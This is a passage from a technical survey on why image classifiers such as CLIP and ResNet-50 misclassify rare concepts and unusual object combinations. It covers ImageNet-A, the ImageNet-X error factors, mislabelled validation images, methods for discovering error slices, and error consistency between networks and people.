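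Some subjects remained rare even when a dataset's makers tried to balance it. The makers of the MetaCLIP model gathered its training pictures with 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. The phrases yielded about 1,200 pictures on average, but Parashar and colleagues found that more than half yielded fewer than 50.

One study found that some of these errors come from the class names given to the model. Captions in LAION, a large public collection of web pictures, use "ATM" ten times as often as "cash machine". Replacing class names with their most common synonyms raised accuracy, even though the pictures and the part of the model that processes images stayed the same. A low score on a rare class can therefore mean that the model didn't connect the name with the object, even if its visual features were good enough.

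### Familiar things in rare combinations

The 4,029 concepts studied by Udandarao and colleagues can form about 8.1 million pairs, so no image collection will show every pair often. A classifier that had to see each pair in training would never have enough data.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP can handle new combinations of familiar objects. They used two sets of captioned photographs, in which the model has to find the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. For each model, they kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in its training data but never all together. Models were about as good at finding the right picture for these examples as for familiar combinations, but slightly worse at finding the right caption.

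They predicted success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} f(o_k)\Big)^{1/n}$$

An object with a million training examples and one with 100 have a geometric mean of 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten would raise that mean by the same amount, but doing so takes 900 more examples of the rare object or 9 million more of the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore see the rare part of such a pair as the bottleneck.

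Some of the object combinations that Wiedemer and colleagues treated as new may have appeared in the training data, because an object counted as present in a training example only if the caption mentioned it. A photograph of a dog on a sofa with the caption "my dog" would not count as a dog with a sofa. The study also tested only combinations of objects, though Wiedemer and colleagues expect that the result may extend to combinations of objects and backgrounds.

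Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter. They counted word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M and scored each pair by its pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

The score is zero if two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. If 1% of captions mention cows, 1% mention beaches and 0.001% mention both, the pair appears a tenth as often as chance would predict. The score divides by the frequency of each word, so a pair doesn't score low just because one of its words is rare.

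Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an ImageNet object with some other thing, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs whose names appeared together least often in the training captions, relative to chance, than for the 5% whose names appeared together most often. Because an image generator may draw unusual pairs less well, they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap there was 10 points, although the pasted picture was at most a tenth of the photograph's size.

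The two studies set different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. In Wiedemer and colleagues' test, the caption names the objects, so each one helps the model find the match. Qu and Xie's model has to name one object, and the other can bias the answer towards classes it usually appears with. Qu and Xie also included pairs of words that never occur together in the training captions, while Wiedemer and colleagues took their pairs from ordinary photographs.

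Larger models and special training have so far done little to close the gap. Qu and Xie compared four CLIP models trained on the same data and found a gap of 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest. Training on pictures with pasted objects reduced the gap on new pictures of that kind from 10 points to 1, but hardly changed the pattern on the generated pictures.

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured the same effect in a wider range of recent models. They counted how often each pair of COCO's 80 categories appears together in training photographs, using a version of the PMI score that runs from −1 to 1. For each category, they then compared the models' scores on test photographs that show it with typical partners, such as a skateboard with a person, and with unlikely ones, such as a skateboard with a cat. Scores were 5.4 points lower with unlikely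 partners for the least affected model, a detector, and 11.0 points lower for a CLIP model. Larger models had smaller gaps, but training on more data did not reduce them.

Because real photographs of some pairs don't exist, Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 scenes, including pairs that never occur in COCO's training photographs. When they trained models on pictures with unlikely objects pasted in, the gap narrowed by up to 23.0 points on the generated scenes but by at most 1.6 on real photographs.

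Researchers have begun to measure settings as well as objects. *ContextShift* (2026) scores how strongly each object is associated with each type of scene and uses the scores to choose replacement backgrounds. It treats the scores as a record of which objects and scenes occur together, not as a measure of how difficult or realistic a picture is. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) ranks backgrounds by how far their meaning is from the object's and finds that recognition declines steadily as that distance grows.

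### What the counts leave unproved

The frequency studies compare concepts that differ in more than frequency. A night snake looks much like other snakes, and ImageNet has many kinds of snake, so it might be hard to classify no matter how many pictures of it a model had seen. Rare animals may also be small or nocturnal and so tend to appear in poor photographs. Neither of Udandarao and colleagues' checks rules out these other explanations, since both compare one concept with another.

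Counting objects by machine can strengthen the correlation. RAM++ is a neural network and probably misses objects that are hard to recognise, which would make difficult concepts look rarer than they are. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation also appears when Udandarao and colleagues count concepts in captions alone. Their plots average over concepts with similar frequencies, which makes the trend look tidier than it would if each concept were plotted separately.

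For ImageNet-A, the larger problem is that these studies count names. The number of captions that mention foxes doesn't measure how many photos show a fox from behind or curled up asleep. The pair counts are more useful because they cover settings, but I know of no count of poses, angles or partly hidden objects in CLIP's training data.

Feldman and Zhang's results are stronger evidence of cause because the researchers changed the training set and measured the effect. But they removed photographs from a collection that the test pictures resemble, so their results don't show whether adding photographs would fix errors on pictures like those in ImageNet-A.

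### Adding training data for ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues tried three ways of expanding a ResNet-50's training data. Their experiments are several years old, but they are unusual in changing only the data and not the network.

| Training | ImageNet-A top-1 (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 2.17 |
| Places365 (scenes), then ImageNet | 1.56 |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 11.41 |
| ImageNet, then 80% of ImageNet-A | below 2, on the other 20% |

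Places365 is a large collection of photographs labeled by type of scene. Earlier work had found that networks trained on it develop more filters that detect objects and fewer that detect textures, so Hendrycks and colleagues thought their errors might be different too. Instead, accuracy fell slightly. The photographs show many settings, but their labels name the scene, so the network doesn't learn from them to recognize a cow on a beach.

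ImageNet-21K has about 14 million photographs, 11 times as many as the standard set, and their labels name objects. The gain of 9.24 points fits the idea that the network had seen too little, but the extra photographs came with about 20,000 extra classes, which may have taught it finer distinctions. The gain also looks larger than it is, because on the steep part of the curve that Taori and colleagues plotted, an improvement of just over one point on ImageNet would be enough to produce it.

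Accuracy also improved without more training data. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, scored 28.2%. The same poses and settings were rare in its training data as in ResNet-50's, so a photograph's rarity doesn't by itself determine whether a network can classify it.

After training on the rest of ImageNet-A, the network still had a top-5 accuracy below 5% on the held-out 20%, when five random guesses among 200 classes would score 2.5%. This is consistent with rarity, because Feldman's model predicts something similar. Suppose the difficult photographs of a class come in 1,000 equally common varieties. With about 30 of them in training, the chance that a new one matches the variety of at least one is $1-0.999^{30}$, or about 3%. With only 100 varieties it would be 26%. The cap on repeated mistakes made ImageNet-A closer to the case with 1,000 varieties.

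The result is also only weak evidence against a single fault behind most of the errors. The 6,000 photographs used for the extra training are under 0.5% of what the network had already learned from, and a fault in its early layers might need far more training to change. It would help to know how well the network fitted those 6,000 photographs. If it fitted them and still failed on the rest, it had memorised them without learning anything that carried over. If it didn't fit them, the training was too short or changed the network too little to provide much evidence either way.

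## Sorting the remaining errors by cause

Experiments that test one cause at a time can show that backgrounds, textures or rare poses make classifiers fail, but not what share of errors each cause accounts for. To estimate those shares, researchers need to check every image in a test set for many possible causes, including the images that classifiers get right. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) did this for ImageNet's validation set in *ImageNet-X*.

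### Sixteen ways to differ from a typical picture

An annotator saw each picture next to three prototypes of its class and ticked every one of 16 factors on which it differed, such as pose, colour, lighting, and other objects blocking the view. The annotator also described the difference in a sentence and summed it up in a word or two. The sample form for a cow on a beach has six ticks, including pose, background and small size, and the description "cow in water at the beach".

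The annotators marked all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 random training images. The prototypes were the three pictures of each class that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence.

Annotators ticked several factors for most pictures, so Idrissi and colleagues chose one main factor for each picture. They used a language model to turn the annotator's description and the names of the ticked factors into vectors, then kept the factor whose vector was most similar to the description's. The table gives the validation counts for ten of the factors.

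| Factor | Pictures with this factor ticked | Pictures with it as the main factor |
|---|---|---|
| Pose or position | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Smaller object | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Subcategory (an unusual type or breed) | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Blocked by another object | 219 | 80 |
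| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |

The reduction to one main factor favours some factors over others. Pose stayed the main factor for 38% of the pictures where annotators ticked it, compared with only 2% for "multiple objects". People describing a picture tend to name the second object instead of writing that there are several, so the text match probably misses many of these cases.

### The error ratio

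To see which factors go with mistakes, Idrissi and colleagues divide a model's error rate on the pictures with a given main factor by its overall error rate. Let $E$ be the event that the model gets a picture wrong, and $A$ the event that the picture has that main factor. Bayes' rule says that $P(E\mid A)=P(A\mid E)\,P(E)/P(A)$, and dividing both sides by $P(E)$ gives a second form of the ratio:

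$$\text{error ratio}=\frac{1-\mathrm{acc}(A)}{1-\mathrm{acc}}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E)}=\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(A)}$$

The last expression is the factor's share among the errors divided by its share among all pictures. A ratio of 1 means the factor is as common among the errors as among all pictures. ImageNet-A can supply only the numerator, because the filter removed the pictures that were classified correctly.

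Idrissi and colleagues give the example of a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, or an overall error rate of 16%. Its error ratios for texture, occlusion (something partly hides the object) and subcategory are between 2.02 and 2.11, so for each factor it gets 32% to 34% of the affected pictures wrong.

A factor can have a high ratio and still explain few errors. The model makes about 8,000 mistakes on the 50,000 pictures. Texture has a ratio of 2.1, so about 95 of those mistakes are on the 283 texture pictures. Texture, subcategory or blocking by another object is the main factor in 949 pictures, which would contain roughly 310 mistakes, or 4% of the total. Pose or background is the main factor in 60% of the pictures, so even with a ratio of 0.8 those pictures would contain nearly half of all the mistakes.

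The ratios are also uncertain because the groups are small. If a model gets a third of 80 pictures wrong, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.7. The range is wider for "multiple objects", which has 41 pictures.

Comparing ratios between models can also mislead. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports lower ratios for CLIP models than for models trained on ImageNet's labels, but the CLIP models' overall accuracy was 18 points lower. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and a texture ratio of 2 would get 40% of the texture pictures wrong, while one with 62% accuracy and a ratio of 1.6 would get 61% wrong despite its lower ratio.

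### Which factors go with errors

Idrissi and colleagues studied about 2,200 models. Texture, subcategory and occlusion were the most over-represented factors among the errors, and models also did relatively badly on unusual shapes and multiple objects. They did relatively well on pictures that differed mainly in pose, background, colour or pattern, which are the most common factors. Most kinds of model were weak on the same factors. More training data improved accuracy on every factor, but training methods designed for robustness brought no significant improvement.

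The texture factor marks images in which the object's surface differs from the prototypes' surfaces, as with a shorn sheep. A ResNet-50 had a ratio of about 2.5 for this factor, which Idrissi and colleagues take as confirmation that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. But the ratio doesn't establish a bias. A network that relied equally on surface and outline would also do badly on a shorn sheep, because it would have lost half of its evidence.

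The factors associated with errors also differ between kinds of object. For the vision transformer, blocked views were the main problem with snakes and vessels. Its errors on dogs were associated with unusual breeds and with other objects in the picture, while the dog's pose made little difference.

### Why backgrounds look harmless in ImageNet-X

In ImageNet-X, classifiers do not make more errors on images with unusual backgrounds, yet Xiao and colleagues, Fatima and colleagues, and Karl Li all lowered accuracy by changing backgrounds. These results are compatible because ImageNet-X measures a correlation, while the other studies measure the effect of changing the background.

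Annotators marked "background" whenever a picture's surroundings differed from those in three prototypes, which they did for 71% of the pictures. Most such differences are harmless. A cow in front of a barn differs from three cows on open pasture, but it still looks like a farm animal on a farm. Suppose that 2% of the pictures in the background group have a misleading background, which raises the transformer's error rate on them from 16% to 60%. The error rate of the whole group would then be 16.9%, or 1.06 times as high as without the effect. A strong effect that is rare in ordinary photographs would therefore barely change the group's error rate.

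The experimenters, by contrast, put objects on backgrounds that the photographers had not chosen. They measured how a background can affect a classifier, while the error ratio reflects the usual effect of ImageNet backgrounds, which mostly support the right answer.

Choosing one main factor may further lower the ratio for background. If an annotator mentions only the surroundings, the object itself probably looks like the prototypes and is easy to recognise. The same applies to pose, because a slightly different angle is the main difference only when nothing more striking is present.

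### Side effects of data augmentation

Idrissi and colleagues also tested how data augmentation changes the ratios. They trained ResNet-50s with three kinds of random change to the training pictures, varying only the strength of the change and the random seed.

| Augmentation | Ratio improved for | Ratio worsened for |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | pose, partial views, pattern | subcategory, small objects, background |
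| Colour jitter | colour, darker pictures, larger objects | pose |
| Blurring | texture, subcategory, colour | pose |

They conclude that the benefits of augmentation always seem to come with harm to some unexpected factor. Part of this follows from the arithmetic of the measure. Each picture belongs to only one group $A_k$, counting the pictures without a main factor as a group of their own, so the ratios $R_k$ satisfy

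$$\sum_k P(A_k)\,R_k=\sum_k P(A_k\mid E)=1$$

The average ratio, weighted by group size, is therefore always 1. If colour jitter lowers the ratio for colour, some other ratio has to rise, even if the network makes no new mistakes. The rise for pose may mean that jitter made networks worse at unusual poses, or only that it helped them less there than elsewhere. Comparing the error rates on the pose pictures with and without jitter would show which.

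### Wrong labels among the errors

Several choices behind ImageNet-X could affect its results. One annotator marked each picture, although several people reviewed a subset to check quality. The prototypes were selected using a ResNet-50, so people might not consider them typical. Models more accurate than ResNet-50 average 99.4% on the prototypes, but this shows only that they are easy for other networks too. If all three prototypes of a class show the same breed, annotators will tend to mark pictures of any other breed as differing in subcategory.

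Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If a picture doesn't show the object its label names, it will differ from the prototypes in shape, texture or type, and a classifier that names the real object will be marked wrong. Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of the validation set, and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors where the best models did worst. They suggest this may explain the models' weaknesses but leave the question open.

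To measure how many apparent errors come from wrong labels, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 103 classifiers on the validation set and checked their errors against the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. By this count, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, as are 28% of the labels on pictures that a single ResNet-50 misses. All 66 classifiers in the main group, trained on ImageNet's labels, missed the same 1,892 pictures, and 61% of those with a definite new label had a wrong original label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 204 pictures, or 11%, had a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier named.

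These figures depend on which relabelling is right. ReaL marks 15.7% of the original labels as wrong, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is correct for only 86% of the pictures. ReaL's annotators chose among classes that models had proposed. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), they left about 6% of the pictures unlabelled because they were ambiguous.

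Some pictures are still hard to classify when their labels are correct. Guo took 5,735 validation pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that show only the labelled class according to both relabellings. Models not used in the selection classified 44% of these correctly, compared with 22% of the full 5,735.

For ImageNet-A, Guo had one person label 200 photographs without seeing any model's answers. The annotator could judge 140 of them, and 10% of those had a wrong label, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. That rate is higher than Volkov and colleagues' lower bound of 5.8%, but about the same as the rate for ImageNet itself. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to ordinary validation pictures, 24% of those that passed had wrong labels, so the students who picked the final photographs by hand probably removed many mislabeled ones. If 10% is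 right, a perfect classifier would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The top score on the leaderboard is 94.17%, so either the estimate is too high or the leading model reproduces some of the wrong labels.

Classifiers seem to learn labeling mistakes. When Volkov and colleagues scored models with corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points, while EVA-02, the most accurate of the networks trained on ImageNet's labels, gained 0.05.

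### Reviewing every mistake by hand

Researchers can also sort errors by looking at each one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* for a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had listed acceptable labels by reviewing the answers of about 70 models. The transformer's answer was not on the list for 676 images, but nobody had yet judged 221 of those answers because no earlier model had given them.

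Five of the researchers served as the panel and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. In one case, the model had labelled a yellow car as a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of that city's taxis and accepted the label. In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), they judged that the model was right, the picture was unclear or the original label was faulty.

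That left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four categories. It then did the same for Greedy Soups, a model that averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

| Category | Example | Transformer | Greedy Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | wall clock labelled "sundial" | 242 (64.0%) | 172 (69.1%) |
| Similar object outside the 1,000 classes | chinchilla labelled "hamster" | 54 (14.3%) | 26 (10.4%) |
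| Spurious cue | desk with a mouse and monitor labelled "desktop computer" | 52 (13.8%) | 32 (12.9%) |
| Unusual example of its class | odd-looking stove labelled "hamper" | 30 (7.9%) | 19 (7.6%) |
| All mistakes | | 378 | 249 |

Spurious cues and unusual examples, the usual explanations for ImageNet-A's errors, account for 82 of the transformer's 676 apparent mistakes (12%). The mix of causes on ImageNet-A should be quite different, because its classes exclude most of the pairs of similar classes that make up the largest category here.

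The panel called 41% of the transformer's mistakes major, meaning that a person who knows the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. On 1,000 images that people had also labelled, the transformer was 97.8% accurate and the best person was 97.4% accurate.

Vasudevan and colleagues also looked for the source of some major mistakes by using the transformer's features to find the ten training pictures most similar to each misclassified picture. The model classified a hammer standing upright outdoors as a "shovel". All ten of the nearest training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors, and no other hammer in the validation set was outdoors. The model wrongly labeled another picture "dishwasher", and eight of its ten nearest training pictures showed piles of dishes with no dishwasher in view. If those pictures were labeled "dishwasher", the model learned the mistake from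 its training labels.

The search also turned up 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set. Every copy had a different label from its original, often because the picture showed two objects or one of two similar breeds.

### Automating the review

A panel can't repeat this work for hundreds of models. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts errors into similar categories, and ran it on 962 models. It tries the explanations in order, from the least serious to the most:

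1. It accepts answers that name an equivalent or broader class, such as "tusker" for an African elephant.
2. It accepts any other object that annotators listed for the picture.
3. If the answer and the true class belong to the same one of 161 groups of easily confused classes, it records a confusion of similar classes.
4. It uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training pictures. If any of them belongs to the same group as the answer, CLIP picks the best name for the object from a list that includes names outside ImageNet. If an outside name wins, the program records a similar object outside the 1,000 classes.
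5. If Vasudevan and colleagues marked the picture as an unusual example of its class, it records that.
6. If the answer and the true class form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together in other pictures, it records a spurious cue.

The program classifies any error it can't explain as a model failure. For the best models, it explains up to 95% of top-1 errors. After accepting the answers that steps 1 and 2 allow, it attributes up to 15% of the remaining errors on man-made objects to spurious cues.

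Peychev and colleagues checked the program against the panel's decisions on the transformer's 378 mistakes.

| Panel's category | Mistakes | Program agreed | Program found no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of similar classes | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Similar object outside the 1,000 classes | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious cue | 52 | 7 | 23 |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 | 12 | 0 |

When the program found an explanation, it matched the panel's 73% of the time, but most of the matches were confusions of similar classes. For spurious cues, it matched in only 7 of 52 cases, and the panel rejected 24 of the 31 cases that the program attributed to such cues. The program's figures for spurious cues are therefore weak evidence of how often these cues cause errors. The rule in step 6 also needs two ImageNet classes, so it can't detect a cue that has no class of its own, such as a hummingbird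 feeder.

On ImageNet-A, the program explained at most about half of the errors, even for the best models, and attributed up to 6.2% of the errors on man-made objects to spurious cues. Peychev and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-A is much harder than ImageNet. But they had to leave out step 5 because nobody has marked ImageNet-A's unusual examples, and the program has no category for small objects or clutter. Many of the unexplained errors may have those causes.

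### Searching for failing subgroups

All of these methods begin with a list of causes. Other researchers search a test set for groups of similar pictures on which a model does badly, known as error slices, and work out afterwards what the pictures have in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires that the average loss $\ell$ on a slice $S$ exceed the overall average by some threshold $\epsilon$, and that the slice be as coherent as possible:

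$$\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid S]>\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\epsilon$$

The search needs pictures from outside the training set, because deep networks fit their training pictures almost perfectly.

Domino, a method from 2022, finds slices by clustering. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses a version that needs no labels. A separate model such as CLIP turns each picture into a vector $z_i$, and the classifier under test supplies its confidences $\hat y_i$. The method then chooses groups $S_j$ that make this sum as large as possible:

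$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Pictures end up in the same group if they have similar CLIP embeddings and the classifier makes similar predictions for them, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the predictions get. A person or a captioning model then describes each group.

*FailureAtlas* (2025) reports that such groups often lack coherence, because the vectors mix many properties. *HiBug2* (2025) therefore tags every picture with visual attributes first, then searches for combinations of tags with many errors. The number of combinations grows quickly, and some will have high error rates by chance. Crossing ImageNet-X's 16 factors with the 17 broad kinds of object that Idrissi and colleagues use gives 272 groups, and a 5% significance test would flag about 14 of them even if the model had no weak spots.

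*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a version meant to group pictures by setting. It subtracts each class's average vector from the vectors of its pictures, so that what remains reflects the setting more than the object, and then clusters the results. What remains presumably also includes the object's pose and size, so pictures that seem to be grouped by setting may be grouped partly by pose. *CB-SLICE* (2026) forms groups from named concepts that the model uses to make its predictions, which ties the explanation to the model. It requires training a special kind of model and having a complete, accurate list of concepts.

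Tests of these methods are still limited. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), most use datasets with a simplified spurious cue, such as Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird. Finding one planted cue is easier than separating the mixed causes of error in ImageNet-A. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that most studies with human judges never checked whether the model did worse on the images that fit a group's description.

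Even a correct description of a group of errors doesn't identify their cause. If a model often fails on dogs on sofas, the reason could be the sofa, the indoor light or the dog's pose, and *FailureAtlas* notes that a fixed test set makes such factors hard to separate. The group may also have a high error rate because many of its labels are wrong.

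## Whether different models fail on the same photographs

A photograph that one classifier gets wrong may be hard for classifiers in general, or the error may be specific to that network. ImageNet-A can be used to test this because Hendrycks and colleagues filtered it using only ResNet-50s. If the difficulty transfers, other networks will also misclassify its photographs.

### How far ImageNet-A's difficulty transfers

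Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. DenseNet-121, which connects its layers differently, got 2.16% right, and AlexNet, an older and much weaker network, got 1.77%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, most classifiers score at least 90%.

DenseNet-121 classified only 162 of the 7,500 photographs correctly, far fewer than it would have if its errors were independent of ResNet-50's. In that case, removing the photographs that ResNet-50 gets right would not have changed DenseNet-121's accuracy, and at 90% it would have classified about 6,750 correctly. The photographs on iNaturalist and Flickr are probably harder than ImageNet's, but even at 50% accuracy it would have classified 3,750 correctly.

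The filter was so strict that networks could score 2% without making nearly identical errors. Suppose that 90% of photographs are easy and 10% are hard, and that any network has a 98% chance of getting each easy one right and a 5% chance of getting each hard one right. Apart from this difference in difficulty, the networks' errors are independent. Each network then scores 88.7% overall. If the filter keeps only the photographs that one network gets wrong, about a sixth of them are easy, and a second network scores 20% on them. If it keeps only the photographs that two networks both get wrong, hardly any are easy, and a third network scores 5%.

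ImageNet-A's own filter was stricter still, because it used two networks, ten crops per photograph and a limit on confidence. Ten crops of one photograph are far from ten independent attempts, but these conditions would have removed most of the photographs that ResNet-50 missed by chance.

Other kinds of difficult examples transfer less well. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that most pixel changes computed to fool one network work only on networks of the same family. In one set of text questions, those that the language model BERT got wrong didn't reliably fool the weaker GPT-1. This may be partly because filters for text usually remove only the easiest examples, whereas the ImageNet-A filter kept only the hardest.

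### Results for different architectures

Some networks trained only on ImageNet did much better than the new ResNet-50, as Hendrycks and colleagues' results show.

| Network | Type | ImageNet-A top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | convolutional | 2.17 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional | 2.63 |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 6.05 |
| ResNet-50 with Squeeze-and-Excitation | convolutional | 6.17 |
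| Res2Net-50 | convolutional | 14.59 |
| Res2Net-152 | convolutional | 22.4 |
| DeiT-tiny | vision transformer | 7.25 |
| DeiT-small | vision transformer | 19.0 |
| DeiT-base | vision transformer | 28.2 |

Squeeze-and-Excitation lets a network rescale its features using a summary of the whole image. Res2Net replaces ResNet's building blocks with ones that process features at several scales. This change raised ResNet-50's score by more than 12 points, a larger gain than from training on the 14 million photographs of ImageNet-21K.

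DeiT-small scores 4 points higher than Res2Net-50, which has about as many parameters, but data augmentation could account for the whole difference. DeiT's training included heavy augmentation such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.17% to 6.6%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that transformers are better suited to these photographs.

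The steep trend that Taori and colleagues found also makes these gains look larger than they are. Still, even DeiT-base, which has no convolutions, misses 72% of the photographs. Much of their difficulty therefore isn't specific to convolutional networks. Recent models trained on very large collections have much less trouble with the photographs, and some classify more than 85% of them correctly.

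### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two accurate classifiers agree on most photographs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to correct for this. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters, to whether each classifier is right or wrong on each image. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies and $c_{\text{obs}}$ the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Then

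$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement that independent errors would produce. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same images.

Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of 1,000 photographs right. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to both be right or both be wrong on a fraction $0.64+0.04=0.68$ of the photographs, and to miss 40 of the same ones. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 904 photographs, $\kappa$ is $(0.904-0.68)/0.32=0.70$, and 152 of the 200 photographs each classifier misses are the same.

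Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that two equally accurate classifiers agree as often as they would if one copied the other's result on a share $\kappa$ of the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. Each classifier therefore gets a share $p(1-\kappa)$ of the other's failures right, where $p$ is their common accuracy. In the example, that share is 24%, or 48 of the 200 failures.

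Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answer a classifier gives. If one network labels a chameleon "lynx" and another labels it "cliff", the measure counts that as agreement. Klein and colleagues mention a recent variant, developed for language models, that compares the answers.

The measure also depends on accuracy. Two classifiers with very different accuracies can't have a high $\kappa$, because the better one must be right on many images that the other misses. If one classifier is always wrong, $\kappa$ is 0 regardless of the other's answers. The filter left ResNet-50 with no correct answers on ImageNet-A, so its $\kappa$ with any other network there is 0. For networks that score 2%, a few photographs can change $\kappa$ a great deal. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images on which accuracy is around 75%. The best evidence on whether networks fail together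 therefore comes from images other than ImageNet-A.

### Networks compared with people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with ten people on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. Pairs of networks agreed more than pairs of people did on all three kinds of image. The highest agreement score, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and design.

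Networks and people agreed much less. On the cue-conflict images, the average error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. The figure for AlexNet and people was slightly higher, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the brain, had an error consistency of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

Some of this gap comes from differences in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so $\kappa$ between an average person and an average network could not have exceeded 0.56, whereas two people with the same accuracy could reach 1. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 160 line drawings and 160 silhouettes. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the plausible range for $\kappa$ can be 0.2 wide.

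To get such a range, they recalculate $\kappa$ on thousands of new samples drawn from the original images, allowing repeats. Klein and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 comparison of 52 models with people on distorted images. People still agreed with one another more than with any model, but each model's range overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that compares models with the brain, any of the top ten models could have been the second most similar to people in its errors. The evidence for a gap between people and networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that one network's errors are more humanlike than another's.

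### Changing the seed, the architecture or the training data

Networks also tend to fail on the same ordinary photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.6. Given this agreement and the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, both models in a pair miss about 17% of the pictures, compared with 6% expected by chance.

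Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained variants of a ResNet-18 that each differed in one way, such as the random starting weights, the learning rate, the order of the pictures or the architecture. Each variant's error consistency with the original network was about 0.7. Changing the architecture made hardly more difference than the small random variations of the graphics hardware.

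All 13 networks were wrong on 14.3% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, or about 7,150, and all 13 were right on 48.2%. The networks averaged 69% accuracy. If their errors had been independent and every picture equally hard, the chance that all 13 missed a given picture would have been $0.31^{13}$, or about one in four million, and there would probably have been no picture that all 13 missed.

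Meding and colleagues then tested 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, CLIP, a BagNet and a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. They called a picture "trivial" if at least ten of the models classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least ten got it wrong. They found that 46.0% of the pictures were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, so only the remaining 42.5% could show much difference between the models.

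When they removed the trivial and impossible pictures, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases almost to zero. They conclude that very easy and very hard pictures hide real differences between networks. However, removing pictures on which the models agree lowers error consistency by itself. With only two models, it would leave only disagreements and push $\kappa$ to −1. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 models, but it probably accounts for part of the fall.

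Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks also learn pictures in a similar order. The order is most similar among networks with the same architecture, but the similarity extends across architectures. Different networks first learn the same examples, and the more powerful ones then learn others. This would help explain why weaker networks also fail on pictures that a stronger one misses. The shared order disappeared on some artificial datasets, so it seems to depend on the structure of natural data as well as on how networks learn.

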